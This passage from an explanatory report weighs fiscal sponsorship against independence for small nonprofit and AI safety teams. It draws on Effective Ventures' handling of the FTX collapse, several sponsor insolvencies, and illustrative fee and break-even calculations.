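Robinson (2024), who was chief executive of the American charity, later confirmed in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that MacAskill had tried numerous times to post something and that the charities' lawyers had strongly advised against allowing it. As for the pledge drive, Elizabeth thought it reasonable not to raise money just after the collapse. She expected the causes of these problems, risk to sister projects and a shortage of board time, to recur in other shared entities.

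She also had a smaller complaint, that fiscal sponsorship makes payments confusing. Sponsored projects often send cheques in their sponsor's name, so she wasn't alarmed when one of her own FTX grants came from a company called North Dimensions. It later emerged that FTX had used that company for its bank account. A commenter found it odd to blame fiscal sponsorship, since anyone taking money from a cryptocurrency exchange might expect unfamiliar company names.

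### Whether a sponsor can prevent the trouble

The same commenter thought some of the restraint was useful, because angry comments can do more harm than good and a trustee who publishes his version of events during an investigation might influence witnesses. The commenter also argued that scandals spread through effective altruism whatever the legal structure, so separating the projects would protect them less than it seemed.

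Ozzie Gooen gave a more practical defence. He runs QURI, a small group that develops forecasting and estimation tools, and had given up its independence to work under Rethink Priorities. He didn't want to hire even a part-time operator, and Rethink already had an operations team. If QURI's contact there left, Rethink would have to find a replacement. Rethink also watched QURI's finances closely enough that he expected it to object to anything improper, or to remove QURI.

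Elizabeth replied that she had used "fiscal sponsorship" to mean sharing a legal structure without that kind of oversight. As she understood it, Effective Ventures had approved almost everything until the crisis, when it was too late to fix the problems. So the lack of trouble at Rethink was weak evidence that its arrangement was safer. Gooen thought Effective Ventures had shown warning signs. It seemed to him hastily set up for something so complicated.

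A calculation with invented figures shows why the disagreement over oversight matters a great deal. In the earlier example, ten teams of four each save 150 hours a year by sharing a back office. Suppose each team has a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious scandal or lawsuit, and would lose 12 months of work if it had one. On its own, a team can expect to lose 0.24 months a year. Suppose also that in a shared entity, the nine other teams each lose a month whenever one team has a crisis. Every team can then expect to lose another 0.18 months a year, which for four people is about 115 hours, or most of the 150 hours saved.

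But if the sponsor's oversight halved the chance of a crisis, each team's expected loss in the shared entity would be 0.21 months, slightly less than it would face alone. Sharing would then reduce risk as well as paperwork. Projects whose sponsor only signs forms bear the full shared risk without this protection.

Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez, who worked on Rethink's sponsorship team but was giving her own views, pointed to Model L, in which each project has its own company inside the sponsor and keeps most of its own liabilities. This addresses much of the worry about lawsuits, but journalists can still connect two projects with the same owner, and the sponsor's board gets no more time to consider exceptions.

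### What happened at Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as a legal home for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. By November 2022 it housed eleven projects and three independent researchers. The projects included BlueDot Impact, GovAI, the research group Forethought, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford used for events, was also one of the projects.

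Effective Ventures' income had grown much faster than its administration. The British charity's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the next year, according to OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. In mid-2022, Effective Ventures had one in-house lawyer, who had just started and dealt with projects in Britain. Robinson says neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer boards made decisions for projects with combined budgets of more than $100 million. No policy covered what would happen if one project put the others at risk.

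FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. One British trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking fund. Some projects had already spent money that the foundation had promised but not paid, so in effect they had spent Effective Ventures' general funds, which nobody had allocated to them.

The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures on 19 December 2022 and closed it 17 months later. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money after FTX collapsed, and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX funds. But the charity had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew, and had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022. Effective Ventures (2024) stressed that its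 improvements had begun before the inquiry opened.

Both charities also settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that they had paid it $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $4.2 million came from the British charity, which leaves roughly $22.5 million for the American one. All of it came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use, so gifts to unrelated projects didn't pay for the settlement.

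The legal costs and lost time from the fraud at FTX did spread across Effective Ventures' projects. An independent investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but the investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. Even after the two charities that make up Effective Ventures hired chief executives, both boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. For the first few months, staff of every project needed central approval for any public comment related to FTX.

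Robinson explains this policy much as Elizabeth would have predicted. Some projects wanted to speak and others had nothing to gain from it, but they all shared the legal risk. He thinks the policy was too strict and made people trust effective altruism's leaders a good deal less. He is unsure whether having a strict policy was a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits.

Independence would have helped most for projects with no connection to FTX, which could have carried on as normal. Robinson thinks individuals who hired their own lawyers would probably have heard the same advice to stay silent. An independent group that had taken FTX money would therefore have faced similar restrictions and had to pay for its own legal advice.

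Splitting the money among separate entities might also have made each one a less attractive target. One commenter on the settlement expected the FTX estate to be less willing to fight over smaller grants, since its senior lawyers cost about $2,000 an hour.

The crisis also produced some evidence on whether operators should come from outside the field. Robinson concluded that effective altruism organisations undervalue professional experience, particularly in law and finance. A commenter who had wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts listed all the major problems he knew of there and checked whether such experts had helped. They had done better than insiders about as often as they had done worse. Another commenter had tried the same exercise and also found mixed results. Neither published their list, and experts hired during a crisis may do worse than they would have if hired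 earlier.

Effective Ventures is not a typical sponsor. One commenter on the 2023 announcement argued that a sponsor should do little else, and that its board members should be chosen for their time and skill rather than their prominence in the movement. Another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, thought the projects had operated so separately that they gained little from sharing an entity. Robinson still sees a need for fiscal sponsors, but thought it better to start a new one than to repair Effective Ventures.

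### When the sponsor runs out of money

A project can also suffer from its sponsor's own mistakes. Nonprofit Brief warns that neither Model A nor Model C guarantees that a project will recover its money from an insolvent sponsor. A legal restriction on how the sponsor may spend the money does little to help the project once the money is gone.

Suppose a sponsor holds $2 million for 20 projects in one bank account, and its own running costs exceed its fees by $100,000 a year. If it covers the difference from the projects' money, it will have $1.5 million after five years, while its records still show $2 million. New donations keep arriving, so the sponsor can still pay each project's invoices, and the projects discover the problem only when several of them want their money at once.

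The San Francisco Parks Alliance was fiscal sponsor to about 80 community groups. Its leaders admitted to spending at least $3.8 million of restricted funds on operating costs, according to KQED's *SF Parks Alliance to Shut Down Amid Misspending Scandal*. The sponsored groups say it misappropriated more than $1.7 million they had raised, mostly from individual donors, according to KQED's *How a Trusted SF Nonprofit Unraveled and Took Millions With It*. At a hearing in July 2025, former leaders said they had tried to save the organisation and had told large donors, but not the groups, about its finances (Mission Local, 2025).

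By November 2025, more than 100 groups in Philadelphia had learned that the Federation of Neighborhood Centers couldn't pay many of them what it owed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A month later, the federation's head said it had about 50 groups on its rolls, some of them inactive or without funds there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* puts the losses at more than $400,000. The founder of one affected project told WHYY that a few organisations had closed and people had lost their jobs.

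One Philadelphia group left the federation in time to recover all its money. Its leader had asked the federation for the documents behind a quarterly grant report and received incomplete records, then completely different ones ten minutes later. The group ended its contract in January 2025 but didn't receive the money until May.

These dangers were already evident more than a decade ago, when the International Humanities Center collapsed while sponsoring over 200 projects. Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Global Nonprofit Ponzi Scheme* reports an estimated loss of more than $1 million, much of it probably spent on the sponsor's past debts and expenses.

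The San Francisco groups' claims average roughly $21,000 each. An AI safety team that has just received a year's grant could have $450,000 with its sponsor, so it would lose far more if the sponsor failed. If the chance of losing everything were 1 in 200 a year and the team's average balance were $225,000, the expected loss would be about $1,100 a year, much less than a typical fee. But the team would lose its money for salaries all at once, which is a good reason to ask the funder to pay in instalments.

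News reports can't show whether 1 in 200 is realistic, because they cover sponsors that fail, not those that keep going. A team can learn more about its own sponsor by comparing the restricted funds in the sponsor's accounts with its cash and other liquid assets.

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) shows that in June 2024 the British charity had £27.8 million in restricted funds, but only £26.5 million in cash and money owed to it, after subtracting short-term debts. Some restricted money may properly have paid for buildings or equipment, and the auditors accepted the accounts, so the £1.3 million gap doesn't mean that anyone misused donations. But much of the charity's other wealth was in Wytham Abbey. It reduced the property's recorded value by £8.6 million and sold it for £6 million in November 2025.

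The write-down came out of unrestricted funds, so it didn't reduce the sums recorded for other projects. By June 2025 the charity's liquid assets covered its restricted funds again, with about £60,000 to spare. That margin is thin enough that a project's leaders would have good reason to ask how the sponsor would pay an unexpected bill.

A sponsor's closure can create a lot of work for its projects even if they lose no money. When the Open Collective Foundation wound down in 2024, more than 200 of its projects asked Open Collective, the company whose online platform it used, for help finding a new sponsor. Open Collective's *Fiscal Hosting Options* lists more than 30 sponsors that were willing to talk, though Open Collective had not necessarily vetted them. Many took only projects with a particular mission, location or minimum budget. One had a different tax status, which could have limited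 both the transfer of existing money and later donations.

AI safety teams would have a much shorter list of specialist sponsors to turn to if theirs closed.

### What independence would cost instead

The simplest comparison is between the sponsor's fee and the cost of employing an operator. The table makes this comparison using the range of fees that AI safety sponsors publish and the operator cost of $120,000 a year from the earlier example.

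| Annual budget | 5% fee | 7% fee | 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $30,000 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| $3 million | $150,000 | $210,000 | $300,000 |
| Budget at which the fee equals $120,000 | $2.4 million | $1.7 million | $1.2 million |

General sponsors charge similar prices. Open Collective lists one American sponsor that charges 10 per cent of non-government funds and a British one that charges 4.25 per cent plus a £50 set-up fee. The British sponsor may provide fewer services for its fee.

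The $120,000 is an assumption, and a small team could spend much less. If it needs an operator for only a day and a half a week, that costs about $36,000, which a 7 per cent fee reaches at a budget of about $510,000. Impact Ops's clients pay it very roughly $10,000 a year on average, while a sponsor might charge an organisation of their typical size $70,000. These prices are not directly comparable, because most clients buy only some services and still pay for their own insurance, audits and administrative staff.

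A larger budget usually means more people to hire and pay, so the cost of a back office rises as well. Suppose it costs a fixed amount *F* plus a share *v* of the budget *B*, and the sponsor charges a share *f*. If *f* is greater than *v*, independence is cheaper when

*B* > *F* / (*f* − *v*).

If operating independently would involve fixed costs of $60,000 and variable costs of 3 per cent of the budget, an organisation paying a shared entity a 7 per cent fee would save money by leaving once its budget passed $1.5 million. With a 5 per cent fee, the threshold would be $3 million. If the fee were no higher than the variable costs, leaving would never save money.

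The fee also doesn't include the time a team spends dealing with its sponsor. If this takes 100 hours a year and staff time costs $60 an hour, it adds $6,000, which is more than a quarter of the $21,000 fee on a $300,000 budget.

Delays can cost more. A researcher with a $120,000 salary costs about $12,000 a month with taxes and benefits. If slow approvals twice leave a funded post empty for an extra month, the team loses research it valued at $24,000, which is also more than the fee. An independent group can face delays too, especially while it waits for tax exemption or looks for an operator.

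A sponsor's restrictions are the hardest drawback to put a price on. Most teams will never want to do something their sponsor forbids. But for a team whose work depends on public criticism or on testing other companies' systems, a single refusal could matter more than several years of fees.

### How long it takes to leave

The British trustees decided in November 2023 to turn their projects into independent organisations. Effective Ventures announced the plan on 13 December and expected it to take one to two years. Robinson said that most of the projects had told the charity they wanted to leave. He also thought each needed closer attention from a board, and that their different attitudes to risk had made shared policies hard to write. The head of the British charity denied that the regulator had encouraged the separation.

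| Project | Date it left | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 | 8½ months |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 | 11 months |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 | 14½ months |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | 15½ months |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 | 16 months |
| CEA | Still there when it reported on 2025 | More than two years |

Most of these dates come from Effective Ventures' accounts. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building Sustainable Momentum* (2026) says the Centre's departure has taken longer than planned. When its trustees signed the accounts in January 2026, the British charity still expected to finish the process within about a year.

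CEA's departure was also expensive. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF USA, May 2024)* (2024) records a grant of $990,000 for the American side. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF UK, May 2024)* (2024) records another $460,000 for the British side, a total of $1.45 million. To recover that within five years, CEA would have to save $290,000 a year from independence. A small team in one country should pay far less, because it doesn't need to set up two charities or move a large staff.

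The cost of leaving raises the budget at which a team should leave. Suppose leaving costs $150,000 and the team's own back office then costs $120,000 a year. If the shared entity charges a 7 per cent fee, a team with a $3 million budget saves $90,000 a year and recovers the cost of leaving in 20 months. A team with a $2 million budget saves only $20,000 a year and takes seven and a half years to recover it. A team just over the $1.7 million threshold would therefore be unwise to leave just to avoid the fee.

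In their announcements, the projects emphasised control. Giving What We Can cited clearer internal processes and a structure closer to its mission. 80,000 Hours, which set up two entities, looked forward to greater flexibility and to guidance from its new boards. In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it wanted an operations team better suited to its needs. Organisations naturally stress the advantages of a move when they announce it, but these reasons are plausible for established groups that can afford their own staff.

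Robinson expected the separation to do little harm to the projects' work overall, though he thought smaller projects could find it particularly difficult to run their own operations. GovAI, Forethought and 80,000 Hours have all been independent for more than a year. If they published their operations costs from before and after leaving, other teams could estimate the break-even budget from those figures instead of an assumed $120,000.
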